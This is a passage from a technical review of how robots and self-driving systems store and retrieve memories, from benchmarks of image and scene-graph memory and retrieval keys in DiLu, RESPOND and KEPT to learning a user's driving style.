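| Scene graph | Toolbox 14 at (12.1, 3.4, 0.9), on bench 3 | Exact positions and relations | Often omits colour and texture |
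| Latest-place record | Toolbox 14: on shelf 2 since 15:10 | Fetching the object now | Loses earlier places, and fails if the robot confuses two toolboxes |

*What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these forms under controlled conditions. Its benchmark, MeMoREval, has 53 tasks in a simulated office, photography studio, home and clinic, each with 200 to 300 objects. In the experience phase, a robot follows a fixed script while its memory records what happens, with no information about later requests. In the request phase, the agent starts afresh with only that memory. It answers questions, such as which room an object is in, and submits complete plans for actions, such as fetching the orange mug from among similar ones. The robot carries out each plan without giving the agent new observations, so the agent cannot make up for a poor memory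 by looking around.

Every version of the memory had a text record of the events, which left out colour and texture. Some versions also had model-written descriptions of the images, the images themselves, or both images and scene graphs. The agent could retrieve up to five times per request. The table gives results for Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged over five ways of organising the memory. A task counted as solved only if the agent got every request in it right.

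| Memory contents | Tasks solved | Writing cost per 1,000 steps | Reading cost per correct answer | Reading cost per successful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 39% | $9.30 | $0.031 | $0.055 |
| Text and short descriptions (64 tokens) | 56% | $11.08 | $0.038 | $0.062 |
| Text and long descriptions (1,024 tokens) | 60% | $12.09 | $0.030 | $0.051 |
| Text and images | 70% | $9.30 | $0.026 | $0.047 |
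| Text, images and scene graphs | 75% | $9.30 | $0.028 | $0.049 |

Without any memory, the agent solved three of the 53 tasks. With a handwritten list of the relevant facts, it solved all of them, so its failures with other forms of memory came from storing, finding or interpreting the evidence. Descriptions 16 times as long added only four percentage points. Images did better than descriptions. They also required less model use because no model had to describe them in advance, but this comparison leaves out disk space and uploading, where images are at a disadvantage.

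Images improved on long descriptions most clearly for telling similar objects apart and remembering where an object was, both of which the toolbox question requires. Scene graphs helped most with the layout of objects and with users' preferences, but made no clear difference to counting objects or remembering what was inside closed containers. Wang and colleagues found that GPT 5.6 Sol did better with images than with long descriptions, while GLM 5.3 Flash did not. All three models did best with images and scene graphs combined.

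The scene graphs in this test were unusually good because the simulator supplied the identity and position of every object the robot had observed. A real robot has to estimate both, and may record one toolbox as two objects. Wang and colleagues also completed two demonstrations on a physical robot, but labelled the objects and relations on its map by hand.

### Looking at old images again

A stored image is most useful when the robot can apply a new method to it later. *ReSight* (Che, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a memory around this idea. It stores selected images with the time and, where available, the camera's position and depth measurements. It adds descriptions and embeddings for searching, and can extend these later. For example, if someone asks for the toolbox labelled "Bay 4", a program can run text recognition over the old images and save the results as a new searchable field.

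Two agents share this memory. One answers everyday questions with a fixed set of tools and a limited number of steps. The other is a coding agent, which can write programs, install models and spend much longer examining the images. When the everyday agent does poorly on a type of question, the coding agent works out a solution and turns the reusable part into a tool. In one example, a user showed the robot a photograph of a phone booth and asked how many it had seen. The coding agent first built a search by photograph, then found that the everyday agent was counting the same booth again on each visit. The final tool merges sightings that are close in position and time.

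Another new tool calculates an object's position, because a sighting gives only the camera's position. It marks the object's outline in several images and combines these with depth measurements. On a campus benchmark, the new tools reduced the mean position error from 33.1 to 24.7 metres and raised the share of answers within ten metres from 19.7% to 36.6%, but accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 86.6% to 82.1%.

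A scene graph has some advantage here. DAAAM, which keeps one, was more often close to the object when it used the same language model, placing 52.1% of objects within ten metres. But its mean error was larger, at 36.3 metres, so its bad answers must have been much further off.

Che and colleagues also tested whether the tools work on new material. In household simulations the coding agent had not used to build them, the tools raised success from 37.5% to 65.8%. On questions about a real robot's office patrols, the everyday agent succeeded in 30 of 30 runs with the tools and 12 of 30 without them. Half of those runs involved the three questions the coding agent had used to build the tools. On the other three questions, the tools raised the number of successful runs from 9 to 15 out of 15.

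ReSight depends on the useful images already being in memory. *Learning to Live* (AgiBot's Yuanzheng Research Team, 2026) adds a way to choose which images to store. Its system, LIFE, runs a small model over the video to detect new events and passes only those moments to a larger model, which describes and stores them. From 24 hours of video recorded by a robot in an office building, LIFE kept 1,296 images, about one every 67 seconds.

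LIFE also groups images taken from nearby positions in similar directions into a "view". For each view, a search returns both the most recent image and the one that best matches the question. If the cosine similarity between the two falls below a threshold, the system prompts the agent to compare them. For example, the best match might show a toolbox on a bench at 09:10, while the latest image shows the bench empty at 15:40. Comparing them would keep the agent from sending someone to the bench. But a small object may hardly affect the embedding of a whole image, so the toolbox could disappear without triggering the comparison.

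One test question closely resembled the toolbox question. At 12:30, a user asked where the robot had last seen his jacket. LIFE answered that it was on the back of a chair in the pantry at about 12:18, and showed the image and the position from which the robot had taken it. The owner later came back for the jacket. A robot that didn't see him do this could still correctly say where it had last seen the jacket, but it would go to the wrong place to fetch it.

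The AgiBot team asked six questions about the day, three times each, and LIFE scored 29.5 out of 30 points. A coding agent that worked directly from the raw video scored 24, losing points mostly on people's identities. Both got full marks on the jacket question. The coding agent took an average of 962 seconds per answer, compared with 81 for LIFE, but LIFE's figure excludes the time spent building the memory. The test was small and used a replayed recording, so the robot never had to act on an answer.

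### When the toolbox has moved

In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) inspected 100 failed runs by two models on an earlier benchmark of simulated tasks and attributed 91 to four kinds of memory failure. The agents forgot visual details (35 runs), did not record what an action had revealed, such as that a drawer was locked (31), overlooked changes in the environment (18), or did not apply past experience to a new case (7). The researchers classified the failures themselves and the sample was small, so these shares may not hold for other agents or for real robots.

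Their benchmark has 2,554 episodes in simulated homes, divided into four groups of tasks that match these failures. In each episode, the agent receives a history of earlier events, padded with unrelated activity, and must then complete a task. It may have to find a laptop that appeared earlier among other objects, fetch a book that has moved from the bed to a box and then to a desk, or choose a different drawer after learning that the top one is locked. In the experience tasks, the agent must decide where to put a fork after corrections have shown that knives and spoons belong in a drawer.

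The table shows success rates for Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest of the 16 models tested, and for GPT-5.4-mini with and without an external memory. TeleMem was the best of the existing memory systems, and EMem is the researchers' own.

| Task | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini with TeleMem | GPT-5.4-mini with EMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember visual details | 67.0% | 55.1% | 49.9% | 71.2% |
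| Track changes | 53.9% | 25.8% | 72.0% | 58.1% |
| Remember failed actions | 60.5% | 19.0% | 4.2% | 44.1% |
| Generalise from experience | 75.4% | 41.4% | 25.1% | 62.1% |
| Average | 64.2% | 35.3% | 37.8% | 58.9% |

TeleMem was the best at tracking changes but nearly useless for remembering failed actions. A robot with this kind of memory might know that the toolbox is now in a cupboard, but keep trying to open the cupboard after finding it locked.

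The models without an external memory received the history as text, with only the final image. Liang, Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4-mini as many of the earlier images as would fit. On a sample of 800 episodes, its success rate fell from 36.6% to 26.2%, and each step took 39.1 seconds instead of 4.1. Images were the most useful single addition in MeMoREval, but the agent there retrieved a few images after it knew the request, whereas GPT-5.4-mini had to find the relevant ones in a large collection.

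EMem has three memories. Its spatial memory holds each object's latest place and state, its event memory keeps actions and their outcomes in order, and its scene memory ties objects to rooms, so a mug in the kitchen isn't confused with one in the bedroom. When someone moves a toolbox, the spatial memory overwrites its old place, so a question about where it was yesterday depends on the event memory. Removing the spatial memory reduced success at tracking changes from 58.1% to 46.1%, and removing the event memory reduced success in cases with failed actions from 44.1% to 27.4%.

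EMem's event memory can also summarise several corrections as a general pattern. HIMM, another 2026 design for robots that explore and answer questions, goes further and stores particular events separately from general rules. For the toolbox, an event record would show that it was seen at the loading dock on Tuesday. A rule such as "tools go back to the storeroom at the end of a shift" would suggest where to look if it was no longer there. Keeping the two separate lets the robot tell the user which part of its answer it saw and which part it is guessing. ReSight and LIFE focus instead on images from which later programs can extract new facts.

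### Driving from memories of a place

Cars return to the same roads, where much stays the same between drives, and several systems already make use of this. Neural Map Prior builds a map from repeated drives and uses it when something blocks the view or conditions are bad. PriorEye gives a planner memories of its route from earlier drives. When parking, a car can remember the ramps, the bays and the route to its usual space, but it needs current sensor data to tell whether the space is free or a child is standing in it.

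Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) used this difference to test driving benchmarks in *Driving on Memory*. They replaced the current camera images that a planner called DrivoR normally uses with memories from earlier drives at the same location. Each memory is a set of vectors that DrivoR's vision encoder computed during the earlier drive, stored with the car's position and heading at the time.

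At each decision, the system retrieves up to ten memories from within 20 metres, with at most one from each earlier drive. It adds to each memory where the car was then relative to where it is now, and compresses the memory from 64 vectors to eight. The memories can indicate that there is a crossing ahead or that the road is usually busy, but they don't show the planner the cars, pedestrians or traffic lights currently in front of the car. The planner also receives the car's speed and a navigation command, and on the NAVSIM benchmark, the car's acceleration.

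| Planner's input | NAVSIM, version 1 | NAVSIM, version 2 | Bench2Drive | RealEngine, closed loop | RealEngine, safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own motion and cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 | 88.2 | 53.8 |
| Own motion and memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 72.3 | 28.1 |
| Own motion only | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 | 55.1 | 39.2 |

Higher scores are better, but each benchmark has its own scale. On both versions of NAVSIM, a planner that could not see the traffic scored nearly as well as the same planner with cameras. Replacing the memories with a detailed road map gave lower scores, 86.6 and 40.8, so the memories contained useful information beyond the layout of the road.

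Löwens and colleagues explain the result largely by how NAVSIM works. In version 1, the planner makes one plan for the next four seconds. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, the car's speed and acceleration show this, and combined with the memory of a crossing, they can lead the planner to keep braking. The planner also drove more cautiously where traffic is often dense, which avoids most collisions in four seconds and reduces progress only slightly. Bench2Drive is harder to drive from memory because its routes are much longer, each starts with the car standing still, and the planner's earlier choices affect the situations it faces later.

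NAVSIM gives planners with cameras little extra credit for responding to traffic, so a high score does not show that a planner reacts to the traffic around it, though it may still do so. The result does not seem to come from camera planners memorising the test locations in their weights. When Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested DrivoR there, its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7.

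In RealEngine's 21 safety tests, which add road users to real scenes, the planner with memories scored lower than the one with neither memories nor cameras. Most of the points it lost were for collisions. Knowing the road probably made the planner drive more confidently and hit the added road users, which could not have appeared in its memories of earlier drives.

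## How is a past situation stored and found again?

A car can look up its memories of a junction by position. But a lesson about overtaking a slow lorry applies on any motorway, so the car has to find it by how closely the stored situation resembles the present one. Driving agents usually compare the present scene with the key of each record. The rest of the record holds what the agent should learn from the old scene, such as the action that worked.

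### How DiLu turns a drive into records

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design that later papers often use for comparison. Its agent drives on a simulated four-lane motorway and chooses once a second whether to speed up, keep its speed, slow down, or move one lane left or right.

The memory starts with five records that people wrote by hand. Each pairs a description of a traffic scene with a line of reasoning that ends in the right decision. The language model needs such examples, because without any it usually crashed within five seconds. At each decision, the agent then goes through these steps:

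1. A program reads the position, speed and acceleration of the car and its neighbours from the simulator, and writes them out in fixed sentences.
2. A second model computes an embedding of this description.
3. A database compares this embedding with the keys of the stored records, which are embeddings of earlier descriptions, and returns the nearest one, three or five.
4. The program adds these records to the prompt as earlier questions and answers. Each question describes an old scene, and each answer gives the reasoning and the decision.
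5. GPT-3.5 reasons about the present scene step by step and names an action, which the simulator carries out.

The retrieved records can conflict. In one example, two recommend keeping speed and one recommends slowing down, and the model has to decide which applies.

If a drive ends without a crash, the program picks several moments and adds the model's reasoning from them to the memory. After a crash, it gives GPT-4 the scene and the faulty reasoning, and asks for an analysis of the mistake, a corrected decision and advice for the future. It then stores the corrected reasoning under the key of the original scene.

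In one crash, the car moved right because the model rated its distance from a car in the right lane as "appropriate". The two cars were almost side by side, at 480.91 and 481.25 metres along the road. GPT-4 identified this 0.34-metre gap and changed the decision to slowing down, but it kept the original argument that maintaining speed was unsafe because of a slower car ahead. That car was 51 metres away and the gap was shrinking by 1.15 metres a second, so it would have taken 44 seconds to close. The agent therefore learns from the corrected record not to move into an occupied space, but also to brake for a car that posed no immediate danger.

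Successful drives can produce faulty records too. In another example from Wen and colleagues, the model wrote that 29.55 metres was larger than its preferred following distance of 30 metres. It then decided to move into the right lane after considering only the car ahead in that lane. If a drive like this ended well, the program could store the faulty reasoning as a good example.

### Why the closest match can be the wrong one

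For two embeddings a and b, the formula for cosine similarity is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

The following example is invented, and real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. A car is behind a slow lorry on a motorway. The left lane is clear ahead, but 20 metres back a car in that lane is approaching, 8 metres a second faster. The right choice is to stay behind the lorry. The text embedding of this scene is (4, 3, 0), and the memory holds three records:

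| Stored scene | Stored action | Embedding | Similarity to the present scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Slow lorry ahead, left lane clear ahead, car 20 metres back in the left lane and dropping back | Move left | (4, 3, 1) | 0.98 |
| B: Van braking for roadworks, motorcycle coming up fast on the left | Slow down and stay in lane | (3, 2, 3) | 0.77 |
| C: Open road with no vehicles nearby | Keep speed | (0, 3, 4) | 0.36 |

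For scene A, the calculation is (4 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 0 × 1) / (5 × 5.10) = 25 / 25.5 = 0.98. Scene A ranks first because its description is almost the same as the present one. The only important difference is that the car behind is dropping back instead of approaching, which reverses the right decision. Scene B has the right action, but its description is less similar because it includes a van, a motorcycle and roadworks.

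Suppose the designer adds a fourth number to each key: 5 if a vehicle is approaching from behind on the left and −5 if it is dropping back. The present scene becomes (4, 3, 0, 5), scene A becomes (4, 3, 1, −5) and scene B becomes (3, 2, 3, 5). Scene C's fourth number is 0. The similarities are now 0 for A, 0.89 for B and 0.25 for C, so the search returns B, the right record.

With values of 1 and −1 instead, A scores 0.91 and B 0.78, so the search again returns the wrong record. The key must therefore include the decisive fact and give it enough weight to separate scenes that call for different actions. A description in words may mention the approaching car and still produce an embedding that the car barely affects.

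A key for lane changes should therefore include the gaps and closing speeds ahead and behind in the target lane. It should also include the car's goal, because a driver who has to reach an exit may be right to change lanes where another driver would not. DiLu lets a person enter a goal, such as moving to the rightmost lane to leave the motorway, but it computes the key from the traffic description alone.

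Facts that make no difference to the decision should stay out of the key. DiLu's descriptions contain identification numbers for the other cars and positions measured from a fixed point on the road, so two identical situations a kilometre apart would produce different text. In *RESPOND*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) blame such details for poor retrieval in a text memory like DiLu's, where similarity scores rarely exceeded 0.09. That is surprisingly low for descriptions built from the same sentences, so the figure may reflect their set-up more than text keys in general.

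A bad match doesn't always lead to a bad decision. DiLu's prompt also describes the present scene, so the language model may take the approaching car into account even if the retrieved example supports moving left. But the example then biases the model towards the wrong action instead of helping.

### Other records and other keys

*A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduces Agent-Driver, which stores rules and experience separately. Its common-sense memory contains traffic rules and warnings about risky behaviour, written as text that users can edit. Its experience memory contains scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of real drives, along with the paths the human drivers took. The agent therefore starts with many human examples, and experts can add more while it is in use.

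Agent-Driver searches this memory in two stages. The first stage uses a key made up of the car's motion, goal and recent path. The program multiplies each number in the current key by the corresponding number in a stored key and by a weight, then adds up the results. The weights let a designer decide, for example, how much the goal counts compared with speed. Unlike cosine similarity, the published formula doesn't divide by the lengths of the keys, so a key with larger numbers can score higher than an exact match unless the program scales the numbers beforehand. With a weight of 1 and a current speed of 10, a stored speed of 10 adds 100 to the score, while a stored speed of 20 adds 200.

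In the second stage, a language model reads the descriptions of the best candidates and picks the most similar one. This could correct the mistake in the lorry example, because the model can read that a car is approaching from behind. But the model can only choose among the scenes found in the first stage, and the first-stage key contains nothing about other road users. If all the candidates come from empty roads, none of them will be a good match.

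*AGENTSCODRIVER* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) adds a third store. It controls several cars that can message each other, and each car has a common-sense memory, an experience memory and a reflection memory. The reflection memory holds mistakes, the lessons from them and the corrected decisions. People write the first entries for this store as well, by choosing scenes with bad decisions and explaining what went wrong. As in DiLu, the key is an embedding of the scene description.

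AgentsCoDriver also reflects more often than DiLu. After each decision, one language model scores it and another writes feedback, and the system stores both. The agent can therefore learn from a risky move that happened to end well. However, the score is one model's opinion of another model's decision, not an observed outcome like a crash.

RESPOND, built by Chen and colleagues, replaces the text key with a grid of risk levels. The grid has three columns, for the car's own lane and the lanes on either side, and five rows, from behind the car to in front of it. For most cells, a program estimates the area of road that each vehicle's motion puts at risk and measures how much the other vehicle's area overlaps with the car's. It then divides the overlap by the area of whichever vehicle is behind. A result below 0.34 counts as 0 (safe), and higher results count as 1 (attention), 2 (danger) or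 3 (critical). Cells beyond the edge of the road get a 1. In the car's own lane, the risk from nearby vehicles depends on the time left before a collision, and vehicles more than 30 metres away count as 0.

Each record pairs an action with the 15 numbers, which serve as its key. The program also stores each record's mirror image, so what it learns about the left lane also applies to the right. In a dangerous situation, RESPOND first looks for a record with exactly the same 15 numbers. If it finds one marked as reliable, the car repeats the stored action without calling a language model.

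An exact match avoids the mistake in the lorry example because the approaching car changes the number in a grid cell behind and to the left, but a search for the nearest grid might still make it. Suppose scene A differs from the present scene by 2 in that cell alone, so its distance is 2. A scene that differs by 1 in each of five harmless cells is √5, or about 2.2, away, so the search would return scene A instead. Chen and colleagues found that approximate matching did worse than exact matching, and they explain it in a similar way.

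However, exact matches can be rare. There are 4¹⁵ possible grids, or about 1.07 billion, although many would never occur in traffic. RESPOND therefore has a second layer of simpler patterns, each covering only part of the grid. A pattern for the front may suggest changing lanes when something blocks the way, and a pattern for the left may rule out moving there. In the lorry example, these patterns would leave the language model to choose between slowing down and, if the right lane is free, moving right.

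RESPOND creates many of these patterns after collisions. If the car hit something while changing lanes, a program records that the move is unsafe with that arrangement of risks. For other collisions, GPT-4o examines the moments before and after the crash and proposes a better action. The program immediately marks that action as fully reliable, so the car may later take an untested action in a dangerous situation.

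A grid also leaves out whatever its designer did not anticipate. RESPOND calculates risk mainly from the front point of each vehicle, which works poorly for long lorries. Its cells don't distinguish a lorry from a motorcycle and cannot represent a traffic light.

*KEPT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the choice to a neural network. To make each key, a video encoder compresses seven front-camera images, taken half a second apart over three seconds, into an embedding of 128 numbers. The encoder learns without human labels, through a training task that pushes the embeddings of different clips apart and concentrates on the clips it confuses most easily. Each record contains the path that the human driver took next. A vision-language model compares the retrieved scenes with the present one and writes a path for the following three seconds.

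Unlike a single image, a clip can show that a pedestrian is speeding up or that the car ahead has begun to brake. But nobody can tell what each of the 128 numbers in the key stands for, so an engineer has to test whether a particular fact affects the key. Facts that the front camera does not capture cannot affect it. The table applies this test to the approaching car in the lorry example.

| System | What the key describes | Could the key reveal the car approaching from behind? |
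|---|---|---|
| DiLu and AgentsCoDriver | The scene in words | Yes, if the description mentions it, but it may have little effect on the embedding |
| Agent-Driver | Own motion, goal and recent path | No, though the language model may notice it in the second stage |
| RESPOND | Risk in 15 cells around the car | Yes, as a higher number behind and to the left |
| KEPT | Three seconds of front-camera images | No |

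Household robots face the same problem. In the fork task from EmbodiedMemory-Bench, a key based on the object's name might miss the records about knives and spoons, while one based on its use, such as "cutlery", would find them. The locked drawer in the same benchmark is closer to the lorry example. The instruction "Put the fork in the drawer" is the same whether or not the drawer is locked, so the key has to include the drawer's state as well as the instruction.

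### How many records to retrieve

Retrieving several records gives the planner some protection against a bad first match. In the lorry example, a search for one record returns only the advice to move left. A search for two also returns scene B, from which the language model can infer that the decision depends on what is coming from behind. The search doesn't make this inference for the model, and it still ranks the wrong advice first.

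Both text-based systems did better in tests when they retrieved more records. With 40 records in the memory, DiLu's median run lasted 25 of 30 seconds with one retrieved record and 27 with three, and nearly all runs succeeded with five. In AgentsCoDriver's motorway test with one controlled car, the average run lasted 6.4 seconds with one record and 17.3 with five. Each setting had only ten runs.

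These results are weaker evidence about the search than they seem. AgentsCoDriver had ten records in memory, so retrieving five showed the model half of them. DiLu's smallest memory held five records, so a search for five returned all of them, regardless of their similarity to the present scene. Extra examples also show the model how to lay out its reasoning, which could help even if their scenes have little in common with the present one.

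The choice matters more in a large memory. A search for the nearest K records always returns K records, even if the memory holds nothing similar. With K set to three, the planner in the lorry example would also receive scene C, an open road with a similarity of 0.36. A minimum similarity would exclude such records, but only a better key could exclude scene A, which scores 0.98.

### Searching in the time a decision allows

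Comparing keys is fast when the memory is small. Searching a memory of 34,000 scenes, about the number of labelled moments in nuScenes, takes 4.4 million multiplications if each key has 128 numbers. A processor that performs a billion multiplications a second would need about 4 milliseconds. Searching a fleet's shared memory of 100 million scenes would take the same processor about 13 seconds.

KEPT reduces this work in two ways. It sorts the keys into clusters of similar scenes, so a search can check only the most promising clusters. With 34,000 scenes in 100 equal clusters, checking the 100 cluster centres and then the 340 scenes in the best cluster takes 440 comparisons instead of 34,000. KEPT also links keys in a graph, so the search can move from one key to another that is closer to the present scene without checking them all. Both methods are approximate. The best match may lie just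 inside a cluster that the search skipped, and it could be the only record of a rare danger.

The system also has to compute a key for the present scene before it can search. DiLu sends its description of the scene to an embedding model over the internet, and KEPT runs a video encoder. This step can take longer than the search. In Yammine and colleagues' warehouse tests, the onboard computer took nearly 12 seconds to compute the key.

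The largest delay in DiLu probably comes from the language model. Wen and colleagues report that each decision takes 5 to 10 seconds, including the time to reach the model over the internet, but they don't give the search time separately. The simulation needs a decision every second, so it pauses until the answer arrives. On a real road, a car moving at 25 metres a second would travel 125 to 250 metres before the decision arrived. In the lorry example, the car behind would draw level after 2.5 seconds, so the situation that prompted the search would be over by then.

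Those delays date from 2023, and faster models on the car's own computer could shorten them considerably. But several later designs add more model calls. Agent-Driver uses a language model to choose what to perceive, pick the best memory, identify important objects, make a general plan and write the path. Mao and colleagues could not time these steps accurately because they used OpenAI's models through its API. AgentsCoDriver's scoring and feedback add two calls per decision. These could run after the car has acted, as DiLu's reflection does, as long as the next decision doesn't depend on them.

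RESPOND saves time by avoiding the language model where it can. It repeats stored actions in dangerous situations, and also in calm ones when the action in the matching record is to carry on as before, which covers most motorway driving. When Chen and colleagues turned off the rules and relied on the language model alone, response times doubled. The shortcut is most useful in an emergency, but if the 15 numbers match and the scene differs in a way the grid leaves out, the car repeats the old action without first using the language model to check the present scene.

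## How can a vehicle learn and remember its user's driving style?

In the lorry example, only one choice was safe, because a faster car was approaching in the left lane. If that lane were empty, one driver would overtake at once and another would follow the lorry for ten minutes. Both choices would be safe, so the car can't use records of past outcomes to choose between them. It also has to remember how the person on board likes to travel.

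Researchers describe driving style with quantities that a car can log. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) measured average speed, the number of lane changes, the gap to the car ahead and the gap a driver leaves when merging back. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added acceleration and travel time. Harsh braking shows up as strong negative acceleration and as jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Gaps are easier to compare in seconds than in metres, since a 30-metre gap is 1.5 seconds at 20 metres a second but only one second at 30 metres a second.

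A driving style is a pattern over many trips, whereas a request such as "I'm in a hurry" applies to one. A car that stores the request as a habit will keep hurrying on later trips, and one that ignores the user's habits when it gets the request may overtake too aggressively for a cautious person. Many requests don't mention driving, so the car has to infer, for example, that "I feel a bit motion-sick right now" is a request for gentler driving.

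### Three ways to store a style

| | Log of commands and feedback | User embedding | Explicit settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Hurry up"; target speed 40 km/h; "a bit too fast" | Three numbers with no separate meanings | Gap of 2 seconds; 80 km/h on this road |
| Where it comes from | What the user says | How the user drives, or a questionnaire | Engineers, the user or earlier drives |
| How to correct it | Give new feedback or delete an entry | Drive some more or answer again | Change the number |
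| Main weakness | The model has to interpret every comment | People can't read it | It covers only what the designers made adjustable |

### Talk2Drive's log

*LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes Talk2Drive, a system that keeps a log of the user's history. A speech recogniser turns the user's request into text. GPT-4, running in the cloud, receives this text along with the user's history, the car's speed, the weather, the traffic and the speed limit. The model then writes a short program that changes settings such as the target speed and the look-ahead distance, which is how far along the path the car aims when it steers. Conventional driving software drives the car with these settings, and a rule-based check blocks programs that would, for example, make the car exceed the speed limit.

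Afterwards, the user can comment on the result. The car saves the command, the program and the comment as text in that user's profile. If a user's reactions to similar commands differ, the model prioritizes the latest one. GPT-4 took about 1.2 to 1.8 seconds to respond, which Cui and colleagues consider acceptable for a command like "drive more conservatively" but far too slow for emergency braking.

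Researchers tested Talk2Drive in a converted Lexus with seven drivers, on a test track and in a car park. They mainly measured the takeover rate, defined here as the share of commands after which a dissatisfied driver took back control. Talk2Drive reduced takeovers by at least 56% in every setting compared with a system that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate". But that comparison mainly tests how well the car understands language.

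The test of the memory itself was smaller. Three drivers rode along a fixed path in the car park, and the car changed only its speed.

| Driver | Takeover rate without memory | Takeover rate with memory | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.07 | 50.0% |
| B | 0.23 | 0.08 | 65.2% |
| C | 0.29 | 0.18 | 37.9% |

An earlier paper on the system, *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (2023), states in its summary that the memory reduces takeovers by up to 65.2%. In the paper's table, this is the result for the driver who benefited most. On average, the memory halved the takeover rate, from 0.22 to 0.11.

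The table gives takeover rates but not the number of commands, so the differences may reflect very few events. If driver A gave 14 commands in each condition, for instance, rates of 0.14 and 0.07 would mean two takeovers without the memory and one with it. All three drivers took over less often with the memory, but if it had no effect and each driver was equally likely to do better or worse, all three would still improve one time in eight.

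### A log that the car can search

The same research group then moved the model into the car. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, fine-tuned a vision-language model small enough to run on the car's own computer, with an average delay of 1.6 seconds. It receives a camera image and a spoken request, and sets six numbers that control how the car steers and changes speed. Three of them determine acceleration:

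acceleration = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of the error

The error is the desired speed minus the current speed. If the car is travelling at 40 km/h and should be at 50, the error is 2.8 metres per second. With P at 0.3, the first term contributes a gentle acceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared. Raising P to 0.6 increases this to 1.7, so the ride feels much sportier even though the target speed is the same.

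Each user has a separate store of records. Each record contains a request, a description of the scene, the six settings and the user's feedback. When the user makes a new request, the system retrieves the records with the most similar requests. It doesn't compare scenes, so "go faster" on a dry afternoon can retrieve a record from a snowy night, and the model has to detect the difference itself.

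In the main test, seven people aged 23 to 30 rode through acceleration, lane-change and turning manoeuvres without knowing which system was driving. With indirect requests, they took over in 8.33% of trips with the new system and 36.11% with a conventional controller on default settings. For the memory, Cui and colleagues ran a separate comparison with only three participants:

| System | Average takeover rate |
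|---|---|
| Model with memory | 6.67% |
| Same model without memory | 24.44% |
| Conventional controller | 44.44% |

These percentages correspond exactly to 3, 11 and 20 takeovers in 45 trips. The paper doesn't list the counts, but 45 trips would fit three people each giving five requests in each of three manoeuvres. If those counts are right, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 3 and 11 about 4% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. But the test treats the trips as independent, and each person would have contributed 15 of them, so one participant who dislikes hard acceleration could account for much of the difference.

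Both experiments are early field evidence that a log can work in a real car. The few people who tried it took over less often, but the experiments are too small to show how much other drivers would benefit. A takeover in these tests also means that somebody disliked the ride, so fewer takeovers don't imply fewer dangerous situations.

### Learning from how someone drives

MAVERIC, an influential design from 2023, learns a user's style from how they drive, whereas a log depends on users saying what they want. It represents each person's style as an embedding of only three numbers. A neural network uses these numbers and the current traffic to predict how fast the person would drive, how closely they would follow the car ahead and when they would change lanes. Conventional controllers carry out the predictions, so engineers can still enforce a safe gap.

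Schrum and colleagues trained the network on 30 people in a motion simulator, driving in light traffic on a highway with two lanes in each direction. For 24 new people, they froze the network's weights and adjusted only the three numbers until the predictions fitted a short sample of each person's driving. Because everyone shares the same weights, the car needs to store only three numbers per user. The network's copies of people's driving matched their average speed with 93.6% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81.0%.

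The network also learned to predict each person's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. This produced a direction among the embeddings along which driving becomes more aggressive, so the researchers could make a copy of someone's style bolder or more cautious. Average speeds along this direction ranged from 54.5 to 78.6 miles an hour on a road with a limit of 55, so an accurate copy of the fastest drivers would exceed the limit.

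### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Each of the 24 people rode with a copy of their own driving style, a more aggressive version of it, and a more cautious version. More than 20% preferred the aggressive version and more than 25% the cautious one. 62.5% rated the cautious version at least as competent as the copy. People who scored high in conscientiousness were especially likely to favour more caution.

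Schrum and colleagues discuss earlier studies that had similar results. In one, people wanted a car that drove the way they thought they drove, which often wasn't how they actually drove. In another, passengers preferred defensive driving, and aggressive drivers preferred it even more strongly. But in the MAVERIC study, people who described themselves as fast drivers rated the aggressive version higher than the copy for competence and trust. The researchers present their correlations as exploratory, and with 24 people and many comparisons, some may be due to chance.

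A vehicle could reasonably start with its user's own driving style and let them adjust it. A system that only gets better at copying that style may move further from what many users want.

### Combining a habit with a request

Drive My Way, presented at a computer vision conference in June 2026, stores a driver's habits as an embedding and takes the driver's requests as text. Wang and colleagues had 30 people drive through 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person also filled in a questionnaire on their background, driving history and usual trips.

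One network turns the questionnaire into an embedding, and another does the same for a stretch of driving. Training brings the two embeddings of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. For one stretch of driving, the training penalty is

penalty = −log [ exp(s(own)/τ) / (sum of exp(s(j)/τ) over all drivers j) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between the driving and a person's questionnaire, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. Suppose there are three drivers and τ is 0.5. If the driving has a similarity of 0.8 to the driver's own questionnaire and 0.2 to each of the others, the fraction is 0.62 and the penalty is 0.47. Raising the first similarity to 0.9 and lowering the others to −0.1 reduces the penalty to 0.24.

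When in use, the car computes the embedding from the questionnaire alone, so a new user doesn't have to demonstrate their driving. However, two people who give the same answers get the same style, even if one of them brakes much later. Since the answers include demographic information, the system may also assign someone the habits of demographically similar people from a very small training group.

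The embedding feeds into a VLA model called SimLingo, and an added component makes small corrections to its speed and steering. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward corrections that brought the car closer to the person's recorded driving. To teach the model to follow requests, they used a second reward:

reward = a × safety + b × efficiency + c × comfort

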